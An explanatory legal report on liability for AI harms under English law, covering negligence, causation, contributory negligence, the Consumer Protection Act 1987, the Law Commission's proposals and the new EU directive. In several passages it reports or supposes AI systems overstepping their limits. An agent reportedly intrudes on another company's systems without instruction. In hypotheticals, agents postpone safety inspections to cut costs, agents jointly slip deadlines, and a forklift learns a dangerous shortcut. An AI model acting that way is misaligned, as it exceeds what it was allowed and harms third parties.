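A&O Shearman doubt that the comparison is as strong as the UKJT suggests, because misusing an AI model can cause far more serious and widespread harm. They mention warnings from security agencies that new models could massively increase cybersecurity threats. Someone with a knife can attack only the people within reach, whereas a criminal with a capable model might disrupt forty hospitals in a night. The scale of the harm is a good reason to expect expensive precautions from a developer that owes a duty, but it also makes judges less willing to find a duty, because the class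 of possible victims is so indeterminate. A&O Shearman still conclude that successful claims will be very rare.

The comparison has another weakness, which seems more important. A knife maker can't make a blade that cuts only vegetables, and has no contact with the knife after the sale, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also look for signs of misuse and close accounts. If the developer had a duty to do these things and carelessly didn't, it is in the same position as the decorator who left the door unlocked, and the criminal's decision shouldn't break the chain of causation.

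The UKJT makes some allowance for this. In a passage that Pinsent Masons quote, it says that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the company failed to use a power to prevent the misuse "when it should have done". The words "when it should have done" matter because a power to prevent harm isn't enough by itself to create liability, as in *Tindall*, where the officers could have closed the road but had no duty to do so.

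A promise to help can make a defendant liable for failing to prevent harm. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance service repeatedly said that an ambulance would soon reach a woman having an asthma attack. It arrived late, she suffered brain damage, and the service was liable. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang 999 because her former partner had threatened to come back and kill her, and he did so before the police arrived. The claim failed, partly because the call handler had promised only to pass on the call. Similarly, a woman might tell an AI company that her former partner is using its model to track her. If the company promises to suspend his account but forgets, and he then finds and injures her, she has a reasonable claim. If nobody had reported him, her claim would be much weaker, even if his conversations were on the company's computers.

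This part of the test also affects developers differently depending on how they release their models. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't stop a particular person from misusing it later, so a claimant would have to base the claim on the decision to release it. A court might hold that a developer who is about to give up all control should test more thoroughly first.

The system's purpose matters too. Pinsent Masons quote the UKJT's view that the more general purpose the AI is, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be". Suppose a company sells an app that finds anyone's home address from a photograph, without checking who is asking or why. If a stalker uses it to find and attack someone, the company looks rather like the person with the shed full of fireworks. If the stalker had instead asked a general-purpose model to identify the street in a holiday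 photo, its developer would look more like the knife maker.

Many claims by victims of AI misuse will fail before these comparisons matter. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of £9,000, her loss is purely economic, so she would normally have to show that the AI's developer had assumed responsibility to her. That may be hard if she had never heard of the developer.

### When the system does something unexpected

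The UKJT is much readier to expect liability when the harm comes from the system's own behaviour. It thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the firm that makes the scan-reading tool can foresee that the tool will miss some tumours, but isn't liable for every one of them if it took reasonable care. The claim makes better sense if it only addresses whether the AI's behaviour breaks the chain of causation between carelessness by someone in the supply chain and the harm.

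#### Storms and landslides

Intervening acts are usually either natural events or human actions. APIL agreed with the draft that the output of a foundation model doesn't fit neatly into either category.

A natural event can break the chain of causation. In *Carslogie Steamship v Royal Norwegian Government* (1951), careless handling of one ship damaged another, which was later damaged further by a storm while sailing to the United States for permanent repairs. The House of Lords held that the first ship's owner was not responsible for the storm damage.

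An AI output is like a storm in that nobody chose it or can sue it. But the storm had nothing to do with the collision, whereas an AI's output depends on the data, instructions and tests that its developer chose. If the developer of the pharmacy chatbot carelessly left out the dose check, the wrong dose is the harm the check was there to prevent, rather than a separate event.

#### Children

The UKJT also compares AI to a child. Mandagere reports that a child's limited autonomy doesn't usually break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately and voluntarily. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a van and its two horses unattended in a street where children often played. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a police officer was injured while stopping them. The van's owners were liable because the driver should have expected that kind of mischief from a child.

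The comparison with a child is better than the one with a storm, because a child acts for itself but can't take full responsibility. It is still imperfect, because adults have all been children and have a good idea of what children do, while nobody is that familiar with a model released last month. Mandagere also reports that the UKJT accepts that a foundation model's output will always be somewhat unpredictable, and that a court might treat it as the result of a decision that wasn't the developer's.

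Comparing an AI to a child removes a defence, but it doesn't by itself make anyone liable. English parents aren't automatically liable when their child injures someone. The victim has to show that the parents supervised the child carelessly. Someone injured by an AI would likewise have to show that the developer or deployer was careless.

Judges probably wouldn't accept a developer's argument that an AI that outperforms most human experts is more like an adult than a child, and so can break the chain of causation. An adult's free choice does often break the chain, but the victim can then normally sue that adult instead. Freshfields similarly note that autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions, but that it isn't always clear that anyone would be legally responsible for them. Accepting the argument would also give the developers of the most autonomous systems the best defence,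 which is the opposite of what the UKJT expects.

#### APIL's warning

APIL warned that when a system learns new behaviour, a court might treat the learning as an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation between the developer's decisions about programming and data and the system's output. Injured people would then have nobody to sue, which APIL called a "justice gap". It asked the UKJT to raise the need for an oversight mechanism in case courts took this view.

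Suppose an AI forklift keeps learning after a warehouse buys it. Its developer rewarded it for speed and carelessly set no penalty for entering pedestrian-only areas. After five months it has learned to cut through a walkway, and it hits someone. The developer could truthfully say that nobody programmed the shortcut and that the forklift hadn't learned it when it left the factory.

The UKJT's final statement gives the developer little help, because new behaviour breaks the chain of causation only if behaviour *of that kind* was unforeseeable. A developer who rewards a forklift only for speed can easily foresee that it might take dangerous short cuts. The test therefore implies that courts should be slow to treat learned behaviour as breaking the chain. The gap APIL identified remains for behaviour of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, but in that case the claimant would often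 struggle to prove negligence anyway.

#### Agents and groups of agents

In a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, the UKJT says that "much will turn on" what the AI can and can't do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Suppose a company that manages blocks of flats tells an agent to cut maintenance costs by 10%. The agent postpones a lift inspection by eight months, and a worn cable that the inspector would have noticed injures a resident. If the company let the agent reschedule safety work without anyone's approval, it was probably careless and could easily have foreseen that an agent with that goal would put off something important. The agent's developer might also be liable if it sold the product for managing buildings and gave customers no way to stop the agent from changing safety inspections.

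The case becomes harder if the lift contractor and its parts supplier use agents too. Suppose the management company's agent asks for cheaper dates, the contractor's agent offers them, and the supplier's agent keeps delaying a part because the job no longer looks urgent. Each company has told its agent never to move a date by more than three weeks at a time. But the agents agree fourteen changes averaging two and a half weeks, so the inspection slips by 35 weeks without any agent breaking its instructions.

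All three companies can say that they tested their own agents and that somebody else's agent caused the later delays. The resident's best argument is that the management company was in charge of the building and should have set a final date that no agent could move. This argument might well succeed, but it depends on somebody being in charge. If the agents belonged to strangers who met in an online market, she might not find anyone who had a duty to test how they behaved together.

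The UKJT's concession that tort law may need to develop matters most in cases like this. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT recognises that highly autonomous agents and multi-agent systems can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways. Judges could develop the law by holding that anyone who lets an agent deal with other agents must take reasonable care to limit the combined result. This would be a fairly small step from existing duties, but no English court has taken it.

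In July 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly intruded on another company's systems without direct human instruction. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* argues that, on the UKJT's analysis, a court is unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an answer to a claim over such an incident. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) applies English negligence law as if both companies were English. It suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if it couldn't reasonably have foreseen the incident, but that a repeat would be much easier to foresee. The same applies to other developers, since they have all now heard about the incident. Even the first time, a developer that tests its models for a dangerous ability would find it hard to argue that it never expected a model to use that ability.

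The affected company might have lost only money, which would make a negligence claim difficult for another reason. UK Human Rights Blog suggests that the company could sue for trespass to goods, a tort that protects possessions from interference, although no court has yet applied it to an unintentional intrusion into a database. The blog also discusses a new form of strict liability based on *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. It says judges are unlikely to create one because most of the reported incidents could already lead to a negligence claim.

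### The victim's own fault

Until 1945, a victim who was partly to blame for an accident usually recovered nothing. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 instead lets the court reduce the damages by whatever amount it thinks just and equitable given the victim's share of responsibility. In July, the UKJT added a passage saying that this partial defence, called contributory negligence, can apply to AI as it does to anything else.

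Mishcon de Reya describe the UKJT's example of someone who uses AI to plan a driving route. The driver knows that the AI's route has significant hazards and that another would avoid them, but follows the AI's route anyway and suffers harm. A court would probably reduce the damages.

Suppose the app's developer carelessly ignored flood warnings, and the driver's injuries are worth £80,000. She passed a sign saying the road was flooded, and the app had offered her a dry route that took six minutes longer. If the judge puts her share of responsibility at 40%, she loses £32,000 and receives £48,000. The table gives invented but plausible percentages for different ways she might have behaved.

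| What the driver did | Reduction | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Met the flood on a dark bend with no sign | 0% | £80,000 |
| Saw that the road was wet and didn't slow down | 20% | £64,000 |
| Passed the flood sign and took the risk | 40% | £48,000 |
| Moved a barrier and drove into water she knew was deep | Chain of causation may break | Possibly £0 |

When reducing a victim's damages for carelessness, the judge considers both how careless the victim was and how much difference it made. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the Court of Appeal set the usual reductions for people who don't wear a seat belt. They lose 25% of their damages if a belt would have prevented the injuries, 15% if it would have made them much less severe, and nothing if it would have made no difference. An AI user who ignored a warning should likewise lose nothing if the warning had nothing to do with the accident.

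Pinsent Masons quote the UKJT's statement that contributory negligence is "never a complete defence". That is correct, but the last row of the table shows how a careless victim can still recover nothing for an injury. In *McKew v Holland & Hannen & Cubitts* (1969), an injury at work had left a man with a leg that sometimes gave way. He started down a steep staircase without a handrail or any help, his leg gave way, and he jumped and broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that his unreasonable behaviour had broken the chain of causation, so his employer didn't have to pay for the ankle. More recently, judges have tended to reduce damages instead. In *Spencer v Wincanton* (2009), a man who had lost a leg because of his employer's negligence fell at a petrol station while walking without his artificial leg or sticks. He recovered damages for the fall, reduced by a third.

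#### Who should have checked?

The UKJT thinks the defence is particularly likely to apply to commercial users of AI. Its examples are a user who doesn't follow a system's instructions and warnings, or doesn't step in when errors first appear. Enyo Law report that a court is less likely to blame a non-commercial user, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say that how far the user verified the output will also matter. For example, a haulage firm that plans 300 journeys a day can reasonably check its software against flood warnings, while a tourist in a hire car may have no other source of information.

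The supplier's warnings and advertising should also matter. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the user work out which answers to doubt. A warning that the app doesn't take floods into account is much more useful, and a driver who ignored it would have a weaker case. A company will also find it hard to blame a customer for not checking things if it advertised its product as a way to avoid doing so.

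However, many commercial users have contracts with their suppliers, and the 1945 Act doesn't reduce damages for breaking a strict contractual promise, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1994). If the retailer's forecasting tool falls below the 95% accuracy its developer guaranteed, the developer can't use the Act to reduce the damages, even if the retailer carelessly ignored some odd-looking forecasts. The developer could do so if it had promised only to take reasonable care and owed the same duty in tort. So the defence may be unavailable in some of the commercial disputes where the UKJT most expects it.

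Only the claimant's own fault can reduce the damages they receive. If a radiologist spends twenty seconds on a scan because an AI tool marked nothing, this may affect how the hospital trust and the software firm divide the damages between them, but it doesn't reduce what the patient receives.

Self-harm is the most difficult case, because the victim's act is deliberate. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner the police knew was a suicide risk killed himself in his cell after officers carelessly left him the means. The House of Lords held that his act didn't break the chain of causation, because it was exactly what the police had a duty to prevent. It halved the damages, however, because he had been of sound mind. The same reasoning would apply to the company behind a mental health chatbot if it owed its users a duty to guard against suicide. A 50% reduction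 would be much less likely if the user was a child, or too ill to make a free choice.

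## Strict liability for products, and the position of software

The tort claims discussed so far depend on showing that somebody was careless. Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (CPA 1987), which implements a 1985 EU directive, imposes strict liability for defective products, meaning liability that does not depend on fault. SCL describes Part 1 as a supplement to the common law for physical harm, and the UKJT treats it the same way.

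### How a claim under the CPA 1987 works

Suppose an electric blanket overheats and burns a woman. She first has to show that a product injured her. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and includes components, so both the blanket and its thermostat are products.

She must also prove that the blanket was defective (Weightmans, *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*). A product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". The judge considers how the producer marketed the product and when they supplied it, any instructions and warnings, and what people might reasonably do with it.

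This test can be much harder on a producer than negligence. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew of the risk, but for part of the period had no way of testing individual bags. The High Court still held that the infected blood was defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. A later judge was more cautious in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip that broke. He held that a court could also consider a product's benefits and how easily the producer could have made it safer.

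The test is hard to apply to AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reports the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc's argument that AI products exhibit "behavior", whereas judges are used to assessing a product's static condition. An engineer can identify a faulty thermostat in an electric blanket, but a hospital scanner with built-in tumour detection might find 24 tumours and miss the 25th without any part being broken. A judge would have to decide how many tumours such a scanner may miss before it is defective. If the manufacturer published the miss rate and radiologists miss more tumours than the scanner does, it probably isn't defective, even though it missed this patient's tumour.

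According to Mondaq's *UK product liability*, the main defendant is the producer, usually the manufacturer. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's product, or imports a product into the UK to sell it, can also be liable. A shop is liable only if the victim asks who supplied or made the product and the shop doesn't answer within a reasonable time. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover everything from any one of them.

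She can claim for death, personal injury and damage to property that she uses mainly for private purposes. She can't claim for the blanket itself, for property damage of £275 or less, or for pure economic loss.

#### Defences and time limits

A producer can defend itself by proving that the defect wasn't there when it supplied the product. It can also rely on the state-of-the-art defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed a producer of such products to discover the defect.

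In the blood case, the judge held that this defence isn't available once producers know about a risk, even if they can't tell which items are affected. A company that knows its AI model occasionally invents medicine doses therefore probably couldn't use the defence merely because it couldn't predict which questions would trigger this. The same lack of knowledge would help it defend a negligence claim.

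Lawyers also use "state of the art" for a rule that a product isn't defective merely because a later one is safer, which causes some confusion. The Law Commission's *Product Liability*, the terms of reference for a review that began in December 2025, uses the term in that sense. The Commission suggests that the rule may need changing for software, since a producer can keep improving software after selling it.

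The victim normally has three years to sue from the date of her injury or, if later, the date she knew enough to bring a claim. A ten-year limit, called the longstop, also runs from the date the producer supplied the product. If the blanket left the factory in May 2027 and sat in a warehouse until a shop sold it in 2029, any claim under the Act ends in May 2037, and someone burned in 2038 would have to prove negligence.

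### A robot and a website

The UKJT thinks the CPA 1987 covers AI inside a physical product but probably doesn't cover software on its own. According to Clyde & Co, it reasons that an AI system isn't electricity merely because electrical processes convey its outputs, and that English law hasn't generally regarded software as a product unless it is part of something tangible.

The orthodox view is that software alone is not goods. In *St Albans v ICL*, one of the appeal judges said that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program itself was not, although he didn't need to decide the point. In 2021, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that downloaded software could be goods if the customer bought a permanent licence. That case was about the rights of sales agents, and an English judge could easily limit the ruling to that context.

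The distinction can produce very different results from the same mistake. Take the girl who suffered liver damage after a pharmacy's chatbot told her father to give her ten times the right dose. Suppose a care robot running on the same model measures out the same overdose for another child, and each child's damages would be £400,000. The robot is goods, and nobody expects a care robot to poison a child, so its producer would almost certainly be liable however carefully it had tested the robot. The girl whose father used the chatbot would get nothing unless she could prove that somebody was negligent.

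There are harder cases between the two.

| How the overdose reaches the child | Would the producer be strictly liable? |
|---|---|
| A robot measures it out | Almost certainly |
| A medicine cabinet with a built-in model reads out the wrong dose, and the father pours it | Doubtful, because the cabinet is goods but the mistake is in its advice |
| A program from a memory stick, bought in a shop, displays the wrong dose | Doubtful for the same reason |
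| A chatbot on a website gives the wrong dose | Probably not, because there are no goods |

The doubt about advice comes from another decision of the EU's Court of Justice, *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper and ink. English judges don't have to follow the decision, but it interprets the directive behind the CPA 1987, and the producer of the medicine cabinet would rely on it. The child's lawyers could reply that a newspaper only carries what a journalist wrote, whereas the cabinet works out the dose itself, which is what people buy it to do. That seems the better argument,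 but a claim could still fail even when the AI is built into a physical object.

ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, opposed the EU's plan to treat software as a product, arguing that standalone software can't physically act on anyone and that people generally accept bugs as part of software development. The robot and the website do differ in the first respect, but the argument is weaker where software controls equipment that someone else made, such as an app that can set a boiler to 95°C. The test of defect can already account for the second argument, because it depends on what people are entitled to expect. They put up with a word processor that crashes, so they aren't entitled to expect one that never does, but they don't put up with bugs that cause overdoses.

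### The fridge fire

The UKJT's main example is a smart fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. According to APIL, the draft said that it makes no difference whether the AI system or a faulty capacitor started the fire, because the claimant only has to show that the fridge was defective. The UKJT "would not expect an AI system to cause complications in a product liability case".

This is right for a simple case. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a mountain bike's handlebar broke and the rider was badly hurt. The Court of Appeal held that the rider didn't have to prove what had caused the defect once the judge had found that a defect probably caused the handlebar to break.

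Suppose the fire does £250,000 of damage to the owner's house and destroys £30,000 of her private belongings, the £900 fridge, and a £4,000 camera she uses mostly for paid work. She can claim £280,000 under the Act, which does not cover the fridge or the camera. If she bought the fridge from a British shop, she may be able to recover the rest for breach of contract. A guest who was burned has no contract with the shop, so the Act matters more to him.

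APIL said the draft was misleading about how AI would affect product claims. Its objections vary in strength.

#### Overseas producers

APIL expects the fridge manufacturer to use its resources to show that the AI system was at fault, so that the claimant has to pursue the maker of the AI chip, who is probably abroad. This part of the objection is mistaken if the chip was in the fridge from the start. In that case a dangerous chip makes the fridge itself dangerous, so the fridge manufacturer is liable to the claimant for the whole loss and has to pursue the chip maker on its own account.

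The objection is stronger when the fridge manufacturer is also abroad. The claimant can then sue the importer, but APIL warns that importers sometimes lack the relevant insurance. If she ordered the fridge directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer to sue, since no business imported it to sell to her. English courts will often hear a claim against a foreign company over an injury in England, but she may find it hard to make the company pay.

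#### Software updates

If the fridge works safely for three years and then catches fire the night after an update, the manufacturer can try to prove that it wasn't defective when it left the factory. If the manufacturer succeeds, the claimant can't easily sue over the update instead, because a download probably isn't a product. The statement's two conclusions about software, each reasonable alone, could therefore leave the claimant with no claim under the Act.

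She could reply that the fridge was defective from the beginning because it had no separate cut-out to stop it from overheating whatever its software did. A manufacturer that plans to send updates for years can expect one to go wrong. She could also sue in negligence. If the manufacturer wrote the update, it will already have proved that its own software started the fire, but she would still have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

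APIL also asked whether an AI update might change a product so much that the original producer is no longer responsible, and whether a consumer who downloads an update from abroad becomes its importer. Consumers shouldn't be liable as importers, because importers are liable only if they import a product in the course of business to supply it to someone else. But this also means that the update may have no British importer.

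#### The restarting of time limits

The CPA 1987 doesn't deal clearly with products that change after sale. Suppose the manufacturer supplied the fridge in 2027 and sent a faulty update in 2035, which caused a fire in 2038. If the longstop runs from the original supply, the right to claim expired a year before the fire. If it runs from the update, it doesn't expire until 2045, so the claimant has the normal three years from the fire. A judge could use the later date only by treating the update as a new product or by holding that the manufacturer had in effect supplied the fridge again. The UKJT's view of software makes the first route difficult, and the second stretches the meaning of "supply", since the fridge itself wasn't handed over again.

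#### Claimants who can't inspect the code

APIL worries that the fridge's owner can't examine its software. This is less of a problem under the Act than in negligence, where it can defeat a claim. If fire investigators find that the fire began inside the fridge, and the owner was using it normally, a judge can infer a defect without seeing any code. If the manufacturer blames an update for the defect, it has the burden of proving that.

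But she has to show that the fire came from the fridge and not from an extension lead, the alternative APIL suggests. Her home insurer may pay for an investigation, because it can pursue the manufacturer for what it has paid her, but the burned guest may have no such help.

A fire is also an unusually clear failure, because a normal fridge doesn't start one. If the fridge's camera instead wrongly classifies some chicken as safe to eat, the claimant may need thousands of test results to show that the camera makes more mistakes than people are entitled to expect. The UKJT's example therefore supports its conclusion for products that fail in familiar ways, but is much less helpful for products whose only fault is a wrong assessment.

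### Self-driving vehicles

Parliament has already imposed a different kind of strict liability for one use of AI. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The victim doesn't have to prove that the vehicle was defective. This removes most of the difficulties in the fridge example, because the insurer, which has engineers and thousands of similar claims, has to investigate the software and, if necessary, sue a company abroad. A policyholder who didn't install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety may lose his own cover, but the insurer still has to pay a pedestrian the vehicle hits.

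However, the 2018 Act applied only to vehicles on a government list. APIL pointed out in February 2026 that the list was empty, although cars on UK roads were already controlling their own steering and speed under a driver's supervision. APIL wants strict liability to cover remote driving and every vehicle with automated features, whether or not the vehicle was driving itself at the time.

Suppose a supervised car swerves and injures a cyclist. If the driver was looking at his phone, he was negligent, and his ordinary motor insurance will pay. If he reacted as fast as anyone could have, the cyclist has to show that the car was defective under the CPA 1987. With the extension APIL wants, the insurer would pay in both cases. That would protect the cyclist better, but it would also make the insurer liable without fault for accidents in which the automated features played no part, which is harder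 to justify.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with a system of authorisation. The Government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The insurer's strict liability will then apply to authorised vehicles, so a car that needs supervision will remain outside the scheme. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needed further regulations before it could operate. In June 2025 the Government said it expected to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and would allow small pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026.

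The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) complained that the draft didn't mention the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a surprising omission from a statement about liability for autonomous technology. The changes that Mishcon de Reya and other lawyers reported in July don't include a passage on vehicles, so the final statement probably doesn't cover them either.

### The Law Commission's proposals

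The UKJT acknowledged that the Law Commission was reviewing the CPA 1987. The Law Commission has since made provisional proposals, which are listed in its *Product liability*. Consultation on them opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027.

The Commission proposes to define "product" so that it includes software and AI systems, whether they are built into a physical object or downloaded. This would reverse the UKJT's conclusion about pure software, so the care robot and the pharmacy's website would both count as products. The definition would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms, which the terms of reference hadn't mentioned. Someone could then argue, for example, that a feed designed to keep children scrolling all night was defective.

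It also proposes a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect. In cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", there would be a mechanism for sharing risk and a rebuttable presumption of defect, meaning that a court would assume the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise.

Presuming a defect and apportioning liability would help claimants in different ways. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a medicine app was defective, and the damages are £400,000. Under the present law, the claimant recovers nothing. If the presumption applied and the developer couldn't disprove the defect, she would recover the full £400,000. If the court instead apportioned liability according to risk, as the House of Lords did with asbestos in *Barker v Corus*, she would receive £160,000.

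Much depends on the meaning of "exceptional". The terms of reference noted that AI can be opaque even to its developers. If opacity is normal for AI, a defendant could argue that a claimant who can't explain an AI's output faces an ordinary difficulty. A judge might sensibly compare the claimant's difficulty with that of someone suing over a blanket or a bicycle, because comparing it with other AI claims would make the presumption useless where claimants need it most.

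#### Who would pay, and for what

The Law Commission would extend potential liability to fulfilment service providers (which store, pack and send other companies' goods), online marketplaces and authorised representatives in the UK. This would help someone who bought a fridge from an overseas seller through a marketplace. It may do less for someone who uses a chatbot on an American developer's own website, since no fulfilment provider or marketplace is involved and the developer may have no representative in the UK.

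Claimants could also recover for more kinds of damage. The owner of the burned house could claim for her £4,000 camera, because the proposals cover property used for both private and professional purposes. They also cover the destruction and corruption of data, so a family could claim if an AI photo organiser deleted its photographs. The proposals would also create a new framework for psychiatric harm, which could be important for claims against chatbot companies. The Act's definition of personal injury already includes harm to mental condition, but it doesn't specify when someone who was never in physical danger can claim.

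The existing defences would stay but be adapted for digital products. The ten-year longstop would rise to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear, and would restart after a producer substantially modified a product, which partly answers APIL's question about updates. If the manufacturer replaced the fridge's whole control system in 2035, the longstop would end in 2045, and someone whose fridge caught fire in 2038 could still claim. If it only fixed a small bug, time would presumably keep running from 2027, even if the fix caused the fire. Lawyers will therefore argue about which updates are substantial.

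The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate, so the UKJT's account of the CPA 1987 is likely to remain accurate until at least 2028.

### The EU's new directive

EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product begins with "all movables", as quoted in Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product Liability Update for Consumer Products in the EU*, and expressly includes software. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would protect a volunteer who gives a model away.

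Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* explains that the directive helps consumers prove a defect or causation through rebuttable presumptions. One applies if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, and another if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules. Both were in the European Commission's original proposal, which New Law Journal (2022) described. A court must also presume a defect if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely. "Likely" must mean less than the normal standard of proof, because a claimant who met that standard would not need the presumption.

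| Question | CPA 1987 now | Law Commission's proposals | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover downloaded software? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, except non-commercial open-source software |
| Who proves a defect in a very difficult case? | The claimant | The defendant may have to disprove it, and there is a risk-sharing mechanism | The defendant must disprove it if a defect is likely |
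| Does it cover lost data? | No | Yes | Yes, unless people use the data for professional purposes |
| When does the longstop end? | After 10 years | After 10 years, or 25 for latent harm | After 10 years, or 25 for latent personal injury |
| Does a substantial modification restart it? | Unclear | Yes, if the producer makes it | Yes |

A British company that sells the same health app in Paris and Leeds will soon face strict liability to its French customers but probably not to its British ones. Osborne Clarke's *UK product liability* (2026) reports that some international manufacturers want UK and EU rules to match, but that many in industry think the EU directive favours consumers too much and worry about the cost of litigation and insurance.

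The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* predicts that European courts will see claims like the American ones over addiction, depression and suicide. Their success under the directive will depend partly on whether the service counts as software or as something connected with it. The directive's recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A chatbot company might argue that its answers are information, which would revive the dispute about horseradish. That argument is weaker for answers that the software generates itself.

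People who lose only money can't use the directive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive that might have helped some of them. It would have applied to fault-based claims and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still depend on each country's own law.

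### The Budget and cyber breaches

The UK Government may also make software companies liable for some losses that product liability doesn't cover. In the Budget on 28 October 2026, it promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the work will build on the Law Commission's review. The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and it isn't clear whether ministers want to let victims sue or only to impose duties on suppliers.

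Letting businesses sue for lost income would be a much bigger change than adding software to the CPA 1987. The 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9bn, largely because factories stopped production. None of the Law Commission's listed proposals would compensate a business for that kind of loss. Martin expects resistance from the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The alliance has argued that liability for software vendors would stifle innovation.

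## False and defamatory statements by chatbots

Someone who loses money by relying on a chatbot's wrong answer can't recover it under the CPA 1987, which doesn't cover pure economic loss. The Act also doesn't help someone whose reputation suffers because a chatbot called him a thief. Three torts deal with false statements directly. Negligent misstatement covers careless statements that people rely on, deceit covers dishonest ones, and defamation covers those that damage someone's reputation.

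A chatbot isn't a legal person, so the claimant has to connect its words to somebody who is. According to SCL's summary of the UKJT's position, a person may be liable for AI output that they adopted, authorised or held out as theirs. The details differ between the torts, mainly because defamation, unlike the first two, generally doesn't require fault.

### Negligent misstatement

The duty comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was booking advertisements for a company, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower didn't. It asked, through its own bank, whether Easipower was creditworthy. Easipower's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference free of charge, and the agency lost about £17,000 when Easipower went into liquidation. The House of Lords held that someone who carelessly gives information can owe a duty to a person who relies on it,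 even if they have no contract and the loss is purely economic. The duty depends on an assumption of responsibility, and the agency lost its case because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility".

People who make a statement don't assume responsibility to everyone who might read it. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor relied on a company's audited accounts when it bought the company's shares. The auditors owed it no duty, because the purpose of their report was to help shareholders supervise the directors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the draft took the same approach to chatbots. A developer generally owes a duty only if it knows that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose, so the developer of a general language model is much less exposed to liability than one who builds a bespoke product. But the developer needn't know about a particular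 user or exactly what the chatbot told them. It may be enough that the user belonged to a group such as visitors to a website.

#### Whose statement is it?

The claimant also has to show that a legal person made the statement or adopted it, or that someone or something made it on that person's behalf. Suppose an energy supplier has a chatbot on its website, under its logo. A bakery owner asks the chatbot whether she can leave her contract in March without a fee. It answers yes, so she leaves, and the supplier charges her a £6,000 fee.

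Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a business may represent that everything on its website, including a chatbot, has its authority. If it does, a court would probably treat Ellie's answer as the supplier's. If the bakery owner had asked a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, she couldn't say the supplier had told her anything. She would have to sue the chatbot's provider, which tells users that the answers come from AI and may be wrong. The UKJT thinks a person who passes on information as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

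The draft compared this with passing on what someone else has said. An estate agent who tells a buyer that "the seller says the boiler is two years old" doesn't vouch for the boiler's age. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because they built the chatbots whose statements they are passing on. A buyer can also sue the seller if the boiler turns out to be fifteen years old, whereas there is no one else to sue over a general chatbot's answer.

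However, A&O Shearman add that the provider may make implied representations about how it developed and tested the tool, or how accurate it is. If the provider had advertised its chatbot as reliable on energy contracts without testing it on one, the bakery owner could base her claim on the advertisement instead of the chatbot's answer.

The UKJT thinks the software firm that built Ellie is unlikely to be making a statement to the supplier's customers. In *Care for Chatbots*, Wills, an expert the drafters consulted, argues that courts deciding who controls a system should care more about who understands how it works than about whose hardware it runs on. That approach might point towards the firm, which probably understands Ellie far better than the supplier does. But the bakery owner trusted the answer because it came from her supplier, and she may never have heard of the firm. For negligent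 misstatement, where the duty comes from that kind of trust, the UKJT's focus on the supplier seems right.

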